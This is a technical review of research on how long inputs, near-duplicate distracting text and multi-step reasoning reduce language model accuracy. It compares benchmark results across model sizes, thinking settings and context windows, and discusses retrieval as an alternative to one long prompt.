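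Finally, the models had to copy a list of up to 10,000 words in which one word differed from the rest, such as "apples" among thousands of repetitions of "apple". All of them made more mistakes as the list grew. Some put the odd word in the wrong place, some kept writing until they reached their output limit, and a few produced unrelated text. Because the output grows with the input in this task, the errors may come from writing a long output as much as from reading a long input.

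### Similar text does the most damage

Gao and colleagues measured how accuracy depends on the share of misleading passages in the input. They filled 128,000 tokens with Wikipedia passages or repeated sentences, plus one passage that contained the answer. They then replaced some or all of the filler with passages that were on the topic of the question but lacked the answer. Replacing the first 10% typically caused far more than a tenth of the accuracy loss from replacing all of it. For one Qwen model, it caused 58% of that loss.

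The softmax formula explains this pattern. In the heads of a Llama model that specialize in retrieval, the correct passage's attention score before softmax was 7 to 10 higher than that of the repeated filler sentences, but only 2 to 3 higher than that of the misleading passages. Misleading passages scored 5.83 higher than filler on average, so a misleading token adds $e^{5.83}$, or about 340, times as much to the softmax denominator as a filler token. If 10% of the distracting text is misleading, it accounts for 97% of what that text adds to the denominator, and making all of it misleading changes little.

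Removing half the misleading passages therefore helps very little. The team tested this by cutting two 131,000-token inputs to 47,000 tokens. They removed misleading passages from an input where 80% were misleading, and unrelated passages from one where only 20% were misleading. Accuracy improved about equally in both cases. The second input kept all its misleading passages, so its improvement shows that unrelated text also does some harm at these lengths. Removing misleading passages had a clear advantage over removing unrelated ones only when almost no misleading passages were left.

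Computer code contains many such near matches. *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) describes cases in which the model edited the wrong place because of code that was related to the bug but hadn't caused it.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) makes the strongest case that similar text matters more than length. Each input contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to complete the code. With 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters was right at least 96% of the time. When the filler was sentences of the same form about various nouns, accuracy was between 11% and 21% for inputs of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

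However, this comparison exaggerates the effect. The nouns in the filler were chosen at random from a list of 51, so long inputs also contained other sentences about the river, with different codes. Nothing marked one code as correct, so even a perfect reader would have to guess. In inputs of up to about 2,000 tokens without such a contradiction, accuracy stayed at 97% or more. Liu's experiment therefore shows that contradictions harm simple retrieval and that neutral text does almost no harm, but it provides little evidence about text that is merely similar.

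### Worse reasoning with the evidence in hand

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that input length hurts reasoning itself. Du and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and a Claude Sonnet model on four tasks: adding three of 50 given variables, solving math word problems (GSM8K), answering multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and writing short programs (HumanEval).

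Each input began with everything needed to solve the problem, followed by filler and then the question. In the main experiment, the filler was essays by the programmer Paul Graham. The table gives accuracy without filler, in percent, and the change in percentage points with each amount of filler.

| Model and task | No filler | 7,500 tokens | 15,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, variables | 96.0 | −59.0 | −60.0 | −85.0 |
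| Llama, word problems | 87.8 | −5.4 | −9.0 | −12.3 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 63.2 | −21.4 | −20.0 | −24.2 |
| Llama, programs | 57.3 | −20.1 | −40.9 | −47.6 |
| Mistral, variables | 68.0 | −44.0 | −47.0 | −66.0 |
| Mistral, word problems | 70.6 | −27.2 | −28.9 | −34.2 |
| Mistral, multiple choice | 54.1 | −13.9 | −16.9 | −20.3 |
| Mistral, programs | 34.8 | −17.7 | −23.8 | −34.8 |

To check that the models could still find the evidence, the team asked them to recite the problem word for word. Llama recited 97% of the multiple-choice questions correctly both without filler and with 30,000 tokens of it, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24 points. Mistral's recitation score on multiple choice, however, fell by 29 points at 30,000 tokens, close to its limit of 32,000. The models recited and solved the problems in separate runs, so a model that can recite a problem on request may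 still overlook part of it when asked only for the answer.

The researchers then removed the distraction in steps. They replaced the essays with spaces, moved the spaces in front of the problem so nothing separated it from the question, and finally masked the filler so the model couldn't attend to it. Masked filler still takes up positions, so the question remains 30,000 positions away from the problem. The table shows the change in Llama's accuracy at 30,000 tokens.

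| Task | Essays | Spaces in between | Spaces in front | Masked filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | −85.0 | −48.0 | −20.0 | −50.0 |
| Word problems | −12.3 | −7.0 | −7.1 | −19.6 |
| Multiple choice | −24.2 | −20.2 | −19.4 | −21.1 |
| Programs | −47.6 | −31.7 | −18.3 | −50.0 |

The larger commercial models, tested only with spaces, were much steadier. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on word problems and about 3 or less on the other tasks. Gemini lost up to 4 points on three tasks and gained 6 on word problems. Claude lost 5 or 6 points on programs and word problems but 68 on multiple choice. Its multiple-choice score fell to 15%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so the cause was probably something other than weaker reasoning, such as refusals or answers in the wrong format.

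Liu disputes that masking isolates the effect of length, because it leaves a gap of thousands of empty positions that never occurs in training. In the test with secret codes, masking 32,000 tokens of neutral filler lowered accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it. Spaces are also an unusual input. On multiple-choice questions, a small Qwen model scored 59.1% without filler. With about 4,000 tokens of filler, it scored 57.5% with neutral text, 53.9% with masked text and 36.0% with spaces. Part of the loss that Du and colleagues measured may therefore come from unusual inputs rather than length. Liu didn't test visible neutral text on these questions at greater lengths, so it is unclear how large that part is.

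Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model first recites the relevant evidence, then solves the problem in a new prompt that contains only the recited text. The table shows Mistral's accuracy on word problems, in percent, by the number of tokens of essay filler.

| Method | 0 | 3,750 | 7,500 | 15,000 | 26,250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 70.6 | 49.3 | 43.4 | 41.6 | 35.5 |
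| Recite, then solve | 76.2 | 71.4 | 66.7 | 69.1 | 66.7 |

The gain reaches 31 points at the greatest length. About 6 of those points may be unrelated to length, since reciting also helped when there was no filler. GPT-4o gained much less. On the harder of two question sets from RULER, it improved from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens and from 63.2% to 65.4% at 128,000. The method depends on the model's ability to find the evidence.

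### Less checking in long contexts

Models may reason worse on long inputs partly because they check their work less. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five models 400 olympiad-level math problems, once alone and once after a long passage from Shakespeare's plays. All five models wrote less intermediate reasoning after the passage.

| Model | Accuracy, percent | Reasoning tokens |
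|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 → 64.0 | 24,180 → 11,876 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 → 67.8 | 28,771 → 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 → 67.0 | 9,240 → 6,252 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 → 70.8 | 29,615 → 23,380 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8 → 80.3 | 23,090 → 19,879 |

The more a model shortened its reasoning, the more accuracy it lost. The plays didn't confuse the models. In the reasoning the researchers read, a Qwen model wrote briefly that the passage was irrelevant and moved on. Its reasoning before the first candidate answer shrank by only 12%, but the reasoning after it, where the model would normally check the answer, shrank by 36%.

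To test whether the context itself causes this, the team took reasoning that was nearly finished, removed the last 64 tokens and let the model continue. With no extra text in the prompt, the model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time. With 16,000 irrelevant tokens before the same reasoning, it did so 46% of the time and wrote "wait" about half as often.

Shorter reasoning doesn't always reduce accuracy much. On science questions that followed an unrelated exchange, Gemini 3 Flash used 74% fewer reasoning tokens and lost only one point. In math, accuracy dropped mainly on the medium and hard problems, where a first answer is more likely to need correcting.

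### How errors compound

Small losses of this kind matter more when a task has many steps. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the model can't correct a mistake, all $k$ steps succeed with probability $p^k$. If a longer input lowered the accuracy of a single lookup from 99% to 95%, the score on a single-lookup retrieval test would fall by only 4 points, but the success rate on a task with ten dependent lookups would fall from about 90% to 60%.

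In most tests of long reasoning, the input grows along with the number of steps. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tries to separate the two. The model has to decide whether a statement follows from a set of facts and simple rules, such as "p holds for X and Y if q holds for Y and X and s holds for X". In the main version, the input contains only rules and facts that the proof uses. It grows from 133 tokens for a statement that needs no rules to 62,000 tokens for a chain of 22 steps.

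Half the statements are provable from the input, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Most of the eight models approached that level beyond 10 steps. GPT-5.5 did best, with 67% at 20 steps. At 22 steps, DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged 97 of 100 provable statements to be unprovable, usually because it claimed that a fact in the input was missing. GPT-5.5 made the same kind of mistake less often. Many of these reasoning failures are therefore failures to find a fact partway through a chain of reasoning.

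In the second version, the researchers asked about chains of different lengths within the same input of about 2,600 tokens. The table shows the average accuracy of four open models, in percent.

| Steps | Tokens, main version | Accuracy, main version | Accuracy at 2,600 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 133 | 99.1 | 85.5 |
| 2 | 197 | 99.1 | 83.3 |
| 4 | 351 | 97.8 | 77.3 |
| 6 | 690 | 89.5 | 76.5 |
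| 8 | 1,329 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| 10 | 2,543 | 69.8 | 68.3 |

Extra reasoning steps and extra text lower accuracy by similar amounts. Going from 0 to 10 steps at a fixed length lowers it by 17 points, and going from 133 to 2,600 tokens with no steps lowers it by 14. But the added text consists of rules and facts in the same form as the relevant ones, so the 14-point drop reflects that similarity as well as length. Three of the four models tested are Qwen models, and some of these ran out of output tokens before answering, which has little to do with the number of steps or the input length.

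Dependent steps have the same effect on coding agents. *ProgramDistill* (2026) tested nine models on restoring missing features to web apps, where some repairs depend on others. Scores fell as the chain of dependent repairs grew, even among runs with similar context lengths.

In *Beyond Context Length*, Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) looked for the same factors in natural documents. They collected 6,550 questions about texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and measured how much evidence each question needs, how widely that evidence is scattered and how many dependent steps lead to the answer. Within each task, they compared questions at the 25th and 75th percentiles of each measure. The average score of four recent models was lower by 1.7 points for longer texts, 2.1 points for questions that needed a larger share of the text, 1.6 points for questions with more steps and 1.1 points for questions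 with more scattered evidence.

Scores were 2.0 points lower on longer texts when the evidence was scattered and 1.1 points lower when it was close together. Both drops are small, partly because the comparison starts at 32,000 tokens and leaves out any loss below that. They are also correlations across different questions, because Qin and colleagues didn't lengthen the text around a given question.

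### Fixing bugs in a 64,000-token prompt

*The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (Raju, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested models on fixing 100 real software bugs, a practical task that combines all these difficulties. For each bug, the prompt contained 64,000 tokens of code, including every file that needed changes, and the model had to write the complete fix in one attempt. Qwen3-Coder-30B fixed 7% of the bugs and GPT-5-nano fixed none. Many of their patches had wrong line numbers or tried to change files that didn't exist.

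GPT-5-nano fixed 31% of the bugs when it worked in small steps as an agent, and its runs mostly stayed below 20,000 to 30,000 tokens. The researchers conclude that agents succeed by avoiding long contexts rather than by using them well.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to length. An agent can run its code, see an error and try again, and it doesn't have to write a whole patch with correct line numbers in one go. The study didn't test single attempts with a short prompt, which would have separated these advantages from the effect of length. Failed agent runs were longer than successful ones, but harder bugs also take more steps, as Raju and colleagues point out. Both models in the single-prompt test are also small, so the result is a poor guide to what leading models can do.

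### What has improved in newer models

Unrelated text now does much less harm to the best models than it did to Llama and Mistral in the 2025 experiments. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tested this with abstract puzzles, padding the prompt with other puzzles that had no solutions. When the prompt grew from 99,000 to 791,000 tokens, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 44.2% to 42.0% and GPT-5.4's from 28.2% to 24.6%. Neither drop was statistically significant. This comparison would not show any loss below 99,000 tokens.

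Models of the same generation still do badly when the input contains many near matches or the problem takes many steps. Adding 700,000 tokens of extra puzzles barely changed GPT-5.5's score, but the model got a third of the 20-step proofs wrong in far shorter inputs. Adding Shakespeare lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score by 2.5 points, but in the document test by Gollapudi and colleagues, its accuracy fell from 95.0% with 500 documents to 16.2% with 10,000. The conventional search model's accuracy fell almost as much on the same documents, so Gemini's drop may be due more to the number of near matches than to the million-token length itself.

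## Model size, thinking time and results at a million tokens

Shrinking a model to make room for a longer cache gains little if only very large models can use a million tokens well. Several developers have tested two or more sizes of the same model on long inputs, which gives partial evidence of whether a model needs to be that large. The results depend heavily on the task and on how much the model writes before it answers.

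### What the long-context tests ask

In needle in a haystack, the first widely used test, the model has to find one sentence hidden in a long text. *Evaluating Long Context (Reasoning) Ability*, by the blogger nrehiew, explains that RULER extends this test with several needles and with misleading ones. RULER's 13 tasks fall into four categories: retrieval, multi-hop tracing, aggregation and question answering (Mai and Attia, 2025, *HELM Long Context*). A program generates the inputs, so testers can make them as long as they like.

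MRCR is a harder retrieval test. The input is a long conversation in which the user keeps asking for short pieces of writing, and some requests occur several times. For example, four of the replies might be poems about otters, and the last message asks the model to repeat the third one. The only reasoning required is counting, but the model has to tell four similar poems apart and copy the right one.

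CorpusQA tests reasoning over a whole collection of documents. Suppose the input holds the annual reports of 100 companies, and the question is which company with falling revenue spent the largest share of its revenue on research. The model must take three figures from every report, drop the companies whose revenue didn't fall, work out the shares and compare them. No sentence in the input states the answer, and skipping one report can lead to a wrong answer.

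| Test | Length of input | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | any | 13 artificial tasks, mostly finding and tracking information | average over the tasks |
| MRCR | up to about 1 million tokens | repeat one of several similar pieces of writing | similarity to the original text |
| CorpusQA | up to millions of tokens | compute an answer from many documents | share correct |
| LongBench v2 | 8,000 to 2 million words | 503 multiple-choice questions on documents, code and conversations | share correct, 25% by guessing |
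| AA-LCR | about 100,000 tokens | 100 open questions, each on a set of real documents | share correct |

AA-LCR requires models to combine evidence from several documents, but its inputs fill only a tenth of a million-token window, so a high score doesn't show how well a model handles longer inputs.

### DeepSeek-V4 at two sizes

DeepSeek-V4 offers the best public comparison of two model sizes on inputs of a million tokens. DeepSeek tested Flash, which has 13 billion active parameters, and Pro, which has 49 billion, each without thinking and with the maximum thinking setting.

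| Test at 1 million tokens | Mode | Flash | Pro | Pro's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR | no thinking | 37.5 | 44.7 | 7.2 |
| MRCR | maximum thinking | 78.7 | 83.5 | 4.8 |
| CorpusQA | no thinking | 15.5 | 35.6 | 20.1 |
| CorpusQA | maximum thinking | 60.5 | 62.0 | 1.5 |

Without thinking, model size matters a lot for reasoning. Pro answers more than twice as many CorpusQA questions correctly as Flash, but its lead is much smaller on MRCR, where the answer is already in the text. Thinking raises Flash's CorpusQA score by 45 points and Pro's by 26, which almost closes the gap between them.

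A likely reason is that thinking gives the model many more chances to look things up. DeepSeek-V4 selects what to read for every token it writes, so an answer of a few words relies on a few selections, plus whatever the model gathered from the prompt before it reached the question. If the model first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, it makes 20,000 selections, and each can build on what it has just written. It can also note each company's figures as it finds them, so the final comparison draws on a short list near the end of the context instead of 100 scattered reports. A larger model can do more of this work inside its layers without writing anything down.

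Rodionov and colleagues found that models cut their reasoning short when irrelevant text precedes a problem. A maximum thinking setting may counteract this, which is another reason thinking may matter more on long inputs.

Pro's lead comes from more than its size. It selects twice as many entries per layer as Flash, and it has more layers, so it can make more lookups in sequence for each token. For a question with evidence in 100 documents, the additional entries and lookups might explain a good part of the 20-point gap. Testing Flash with as many entries per layer as Pro would help separate the effect of selecting more entries from that of size, though for a fair test Flash would also need to be trained that way.

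The near-tie at 60.5 and 62.0, both well below 100, could mean that size no longer matters once a model thinks long enough. It could also mean that a shared limitation, such as details lost in pooling or gaps in training data, holds both models back. The MRCR scores fit the second explanation slightly better, since Pro keeps a lead of nearly five points there.

### The price of thinking instead of growing

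Thinking takes little computation compared with reading a million-token prompt. Even 100,000 reasoning tokens are a tenth of the prompt's length, and each takes at most about twice the computation of an average prompt token because it comes at the end of the context. So they add at most about a fifth to the computation needed to read the prompt.

Flash also uses much less computation per token than Pro. Based on the figures in *DeepSeek-V4*, Pro uses 2.7 times as much per token at a million tokens of context, and about 3.8 times as much at short lengths, where the active parameters account for most of the computation. Flash therefore reads the prompt with about a third of Pro's computation. Even after 100,000 tokens of thinking, its total is less than half of what Pro uses just to read the prompt. Yet Flash with thinking scores 34 points higher than Pro without thinking on MRCR, and 25 points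 higher on CorpusQA.

Prices show the same proportions. Reading a million new tokens with Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4, and 20,000 tokens of thinking add $0.40. If the provider has already cached the prompt, thinking makes up a large part of the bill. Thinking also makes the user wait longer, because the model writes its reasoning one token at a time.

A small model that thinks is therefore an efficient choice for reading long inputs, but thinking can't supply knowledge that is in neither the weights nor the input. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that Flash gets results comparable to Pro's on reasoning tasks when it has a larger thinking budget, but remains behind Pro on knowledge tests and the hardest agent tasks even at its maximum setting. Much of what a smaller model lacks is information that a long prompt can provide, so size matters less when the prompt contains everything the task needs.

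### A smaller model that beats its larger predecessor

DeepSeek also tested the base models, which have no thinking mode, on LongBench v2. V3.2, the older model, has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active.

| Base model | Active parameters | LongBench v2, percent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37 billion | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 44.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 51.5 |

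Flash scores higher than V3.2 with about a third of the active parameters and fewer than half the total. Its lead amounts to 23 of the test's 503 questions, and each score has a margin of error of roughly two points, so the lead could be partly luck. But there is no sign that the older model's size gave it an advantage.

The obvious explanation for Flash's lead over V3.2 is its newer training recipe. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, and some LongBench v2 questions contain far more text than that. It trained V4 on inputs of up to a million. Long-context training explains only part of the lead, though, because Flash is also a better model in general. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that Flash's base version surpasses V3.2's on most benchmarks. Between the two V4 models, whose recipes are nearly the same, the larger one leads by 6.8 points. Size therefore helps when other things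 are equal, but one generation of better training mattered more than a threefold difference in active parameters.

### Llama 2 at two sizes and six windows

An older experiment separates the effect of model size from that of training more cleanly. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (Montgomery, Park and colleagues, 2025) compares versions of Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their windows range from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, all extended with YaRN, the method that slows some rotary pairs more than others. Each extension used 400 training steps on books. Even the longest added only 3.4 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the two trillion used in the original training.

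The team then ran all 13 RULER tasks, with 100 examples of each at every length. The table shows accuracy in percent for the three longest windows.

| Model and window | 4K prompt | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 32K window | 74.6 | 51.7 | 31.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 13B, 32K window | 84.8 | 62.2 | 37.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 7B, 64K window | 79.4 | 59.3 | 53.0 | 22.5 | 0 |
| 13B, 64K window | 86.0 | 61.2 | 51.1 | 28.2 | 0.1 |
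| 7B, 128K window | 77.6 | 55.2 | 43.9 | 38.3 | 12.9 |
| 13B, 128K window | 81.9 | 58.6 | 48.4 | 44.7 | 16.3 |

At a prompt length of 32,000 tokens, the 13B model with a 32K window gets 37.8%, while the 7B model with a 64K window gets 53.0%. A little training at twice the length thus helped far more than nearly doubling the parameters, which added at most six points at this prompt length. Every extended model does badly on prompts that fill its window, so Montgomery and colleagues suggest training well beyond the length at which the model will be used. This helps only up to a point, since both models do worse on 32,000-token prompts with a 128K window than with a 64K one.

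In the versions with a 128K window, the larger model leads by two to six points at every length. Its relative lead grows from 6% at 4,000 tokens to 26% at 128,000 because both models' scores fall. In the versions with a 64K window, neither the absolute nor the relative lead shows a steady trend, and the smaller model is slightly ahead at 32,000 tokens. These results don't support the idea that long inputs need disproportionately large models, but the models tested had only brief training on long texts, are weaker than current models, and don't reach a million tokens.

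### A scaling law with context in it

Ordinary scaling laws predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Montgomery and colleagues wanted to predict the score on a task, and to include the length of the prompt. Their formula multiplies three factors:

$$P=\Big[1-e^{-A(C/C_0)^{\alpha}}\Big]\times\Big[1-e^{-B(n/n_0)^{\beta}}\Big]\times\sigma(n_{\text{ctx}}-n)$$

Here $P$ is the score between 0 and 1, $C$ is the computation used in training, $n$ is the length of the prompt and $n_{\text{ctx}}$ is the length of the model's window. The team fitted the other parameters separately for each task. The first factor rises toward 1 with more training computation, and the second does so with more context. The last is a sigmoid, a curve that is close to 1 while the prompt fits into the window and drops to almost 0 as soon as it doesn't.

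Multiplying the factors reflects the idea that the benefits of computation and context each depend on the other. More examples won't help a model that is too weak to follow the ones in its prompt, and a strong model may fail to identify the task without any examples.

The data came from 12 models, two sizes with six context windows each. The team collected 6,550 test questions in arithmetic, common-sense reasoning and translation into English, and placed up to 511 worked examples before each, which made 65,500 prompts of different lengths. The fitted formula was off by an average of 1.0 percentage point in arithmetic, 3.7 in common-sense reasoning and 0.7 in translation. The first few examples helped most, but arithmetic scores kept rising with more examples for longer than scores on the other two tasks.

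With the fitted constants, the computation factor for arithmetic is about 0.13 for the 7B model and 0.16 for the 13B model. By this formula, no number of examples would get the smaller model above about 13%. The larger model's score is about a sixth higher at any prompt length, because the context factor is the same for both models and cancels out:

$$\frac{P(C_2,n)}{P(C_1,n)}=\frac{1-e^{-A(C_2/C_0)^{\alpha}}}{1-e^{-A(C_1/C_0)^{\alpha}}}$$

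We can't use the law to determine whether long inputs require larger models, because it assumes that size brings the same relative benefit at every length. DeepSeek-V4's results also don't fit such a simple formula, which has no term for thinking. Pro's CorpusQA score is 2.3 times Flash's without thinking and 1.02 times with it.

The law also describes only learning from examples. It assumes that every added token belongs to another worked example of the same task, so a longer prompt always helps. In a contract or a code base, most added text is irrelevant to the question. Within the window, the predicted score can only rise with length, but on RULER the 7B model with the 128K window dropped from 77.6% to 12.9% as its prompts grew. A law for finding and combining evidence would need a factor that falls as the prompt grows.

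The formula carried over fairly well to other models. On five models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, 13 of 15 predictions were within seven points of the actual score. The largest error was for Google's Gemma-2-2B, which scored 26 points higher in common-sense reasoning than predicted. Such errors may occur partly because $C$ combines model size and training data into a single number, roughly $6ND$ for $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens. A small model trained on more text can therefore have the same $C$ as a larger one trained on less, and $C$ doesn't reflect differences in data quality.

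### Claude and GPT on graphs and near-identical passages

Many of the published long-context scores for commercial models come from GraphWalks, a test from OpenAI. The input is a long list of arrows between points with random strings as names. In one type of question, the model has to retrieve a point's parents, which are all the points with an arrow to it. In the other, called BFS (breadth-first search), it has to find the points reachable from a starting point in a given number of steps, which takes a chain of lookups that each depend on the one before. With the arrows A→B, B→D and C→D, the parents of D are B and C, and the only point two steps from A is D.

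At a million tokens, Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on the parents task and 79.4 on BFS, according to Agentpedia. These are F1 scores, which penalize both missing and wrong points. According to the wiki jc-aiwiki, they are averages over five trials at maximum thinking effort.

| BFS score | 256,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |
| Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 |

Between the two lengths, the shortfall from a perfect score grows 2.3-fold for both Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, the more capable model, loses fewer points (12 versus 18) because it starts with a smaller shortfall. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models, so they can be compared by capability but not by parameter count.

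LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* lists earlier models, with 80.0% for Claude Mythos Preview, 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 45.4% for GPT-5.5. The page describes the inputs as longer than 128,000 tokens, but *Section 6*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, gives the same 80.0% for inputs of 256,000 to a million tokens. A leaderboard that collects scores from different developers can easily mix input lengths and thinking settings in one column. A given score is also easier to reach as an average over a range of lengths than at the top of that range, so Mythos 5's slightly lower score doesn't mean it is worse than Mythos Preview.

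GPT-5.5's low score on GraphWalks can't be due to length alone, since it lost very little accuracy when unrelated puzzles filled most of its window. In GraphWalks, all the text is relevant or looks as if it might be.

Scores on MRCR have risen quickly but unevenly. Aigazine reports 78.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 at a million tokens, compared with about 18.5% for an earlier Claude model. Headless Mode's *Claude Opus 4.6* gives 76% for the same model and length, with eight similar passages to tell apart. Since these two reports of one model's score differ by about two points, a lead that small is weak evidence that one model is better than another. These figures can be compared with DeepSeek's only if the number of similar passages is the same, because eight are much harder to tell apart than two.

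Claude Opus 4.7 was better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering but worse at retrieving one of several similar passages, according to All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. A new version can therefore improve in general capability while getting worse at long-context retrieval. A customer who upgrades for better code might get worse answers about a long contract.

### What late-2026 models report

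Anthropic has since turned to tests that resemble real work. It reports only ProgramBench in the long-context part of its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1. The model receives a finished program and its documentation, but not the source code, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The tasks range from small command-line tools to the video software FFmpeg. Anthropic removed 34 tasks with unreliable tests. On the remaining 166, Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden tests, Fable 5 passed 86.3% and Opus 5 passed 85.4%.

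Some runs fill the whole million-token window, and Anthropic considers the benchmark a strong measure of long-context coding. But a single average over short and long runs doesn't show how much performance drops as the window fills. A model could also score higher by writing better code without getting better at using distant text. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which covers the newer Fable 5.2, doesn't break scores down by input length either. On FrontierSWE v2, which tests long coding projects, Fable 5.2 scores 69.9%, compared with 56.3% for Fable 5.1 and 65.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The strongest models often work on one of these tasks for nearly 20 hours, so planning and persistence matter at least as much as memory.

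Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) compares smaller models from three companies with Subquadratic's own new model. DeepSWE tests agents on software engineering, and GPQA Diamond consists of short but very difficult science questions.

| Model | AA-LCR | DeepSWE | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| SubQ Savant | 84.5 | 66.4 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 84.2 | 66.6 | 90.5 |
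| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 82.2 | 71.0 | 95.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.8 | 59.9 | 89.6 |
| Gemini Hydrogen | 72.3 | – | 96.8 |

Haiku is Anthropic's cheaper class of model and Sonnet the more capable one. Sonnet leads Haiku by 11 points on software engineering and 6 on science questions, but by only 0.4 on AA-LCR, where GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest GPT-6 model, scores slightly higher than both. AA-LCR has only 100 questions, so a difference of two or three points means little, and the first four models are effectively tied. At about 100,000 tokens, a cheap model can combine evidence from several documents about as well as a more expensive one. This agrees with the CorpusQA result for DeepSeek's models in thinking mode.

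Gemini Hydrogen has the best science score in the table and the worst AA-LCR score, so strong reasoning on a short question evidently doesn't guarantee equally strong reasoning over 100,000 tokens. The comparison may favor Subquadratic, which chose it and has a product to sell. Developers also often run their own models with more careful settings than their competitors'.

### Windows of 4 and 10 million tokens

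SubQ Savant, released on December 2, 2026, has a context window of 4 million tokens. It uses sparse attention, and according to Subquadratic, the work of selecting tokens and reading them grows only in proportion to the input. The waiting times are consistent with this. The first word of an answer takes 10.3 seconds with a million tokens and 45 seconds with four million, which is 4.4 times as long for four times the text. With standard attention, the wait would grow nearly 16-fold at these lengths.

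Savant scores 92.6% on RULER at 4 million tokens, averaged over all 13 tasks. Subquadratic attributes this strong retrieval result to training directly on sequences of several million tokens. There is much less evidence of reasoning at that length. AA-LCR inputs would fill only about a fortieth of Savant's window. Savant scores 68% on LongBench v2, but that average covers inputs from 8,000 to 2 million tokens. This score can't be compared directly with the 51.5% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base version, which had no thinking mode.

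Fern 0.1, from the startup Mirendil, extends the context window further, to 10 million tokens. That is enough for nearly 500,000 lines of code or several days of an agent's records, according to Yang (2026), in *Mirendil 推出首款大模型 Fern 0.1，支持千万级上下文专注智能体开发*, an article on the Chinese site DoNews. At the full 10 million tokens, Fern finds a single hidden fact 100% of the time but correctly answers only 45% of multi-hop questions, which require linking two or more facts.

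Yang puts Fern at between 100 and 500 billion parameters, which is smaller than the largest models. Mirendil (2026) says that one researcher, working with AI agents, trained its base model in three and a half months with less than $10 million of computation. A developer with a small budget can therefore build a model with a window ten times the usual length.

Yang reports that Mirendil describes more parameters and longer context as two routes to a more capable model. In the company's account, parameters add fixed knowledge, and context lets the model make full use of the information in the task. Mirendil is also training base models in two larger size ranges, 0.5 to 2 trillion and 2 to 10 trillion parameters. If these get the same 10-million-token window and long-context training as Fern, their multi-hop scores will show how much a larger model can reduce Fern's 55% failure rate.

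## Retrieval, summaries and recursive calls instead of one long input

A model with a much smaller window than Fern's can also work through ten million tokens if the work is split into short calls. The surrounding software, or the model itself, selects what goes into the next call. The rest stays in ordinary files, which cost almost nothing to store.

The danger is that the model never sees the text it needs. Suppose a company wants to find contradictions among 500 distribution contracts, such as two contracts that each promise a different distributor exclusive rights in France. Qiu (2026), in *Context Scaling*, a position paper, distinguishes four ways in which such a system can fail:

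- **Availability:** the system can't reach the relevant text, such as an amendment that exists only in someone's email.
- **Fidelity:** the system distorts the text, for example by shortening "exclusive rights except for online sales" to "exclusive rights".
- **Selection:** the system has the text but leaves it out of the prompt, delivers it too late or puts it in a bad place.
- **Utilization:** both clauses are in the prompt, and the model still misses the contradiction.

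The main risk with a long prompt is that the model will fail to use information it contains. Shorter calls reduce this risk, but any step that selects text can leave out something the model needs, and any step that condenses text can lose or distort details.

### Retrieving passages

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program splits the documents into passages and indexes them in advance. When a user asks a question, the program scores the passages by how well they match it and puts the best few into the prompt, so the model never sees the rest. The main risk is that the program leaves out a relevant passage. For example, a search for "exclusive" misses a contract that says the supplier "shall appoint no other distributor".

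An agent can reduce this risk by searching several times with different words. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to translate a sentence from Kalamang, the language Gemini 1.5 translated with a whole grammar in its context. The agent searched a grammar of about a million characters for a word from the sentence, read 36 lines around a match, and then looked up related grammar and examples.

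Cutting text is riskier when the model has to quote it exactly, as in programming. *Skip the Compressor* (2026) finds that retrieving fragments of code often leaves out the files that need editing. Deleting individual tokens keeps the files but alters their text, and in one case the model tried to rewrite a line that didn't exist. The paper recommends choosing whole files and, if the prompt is still too long, removing whole lines.

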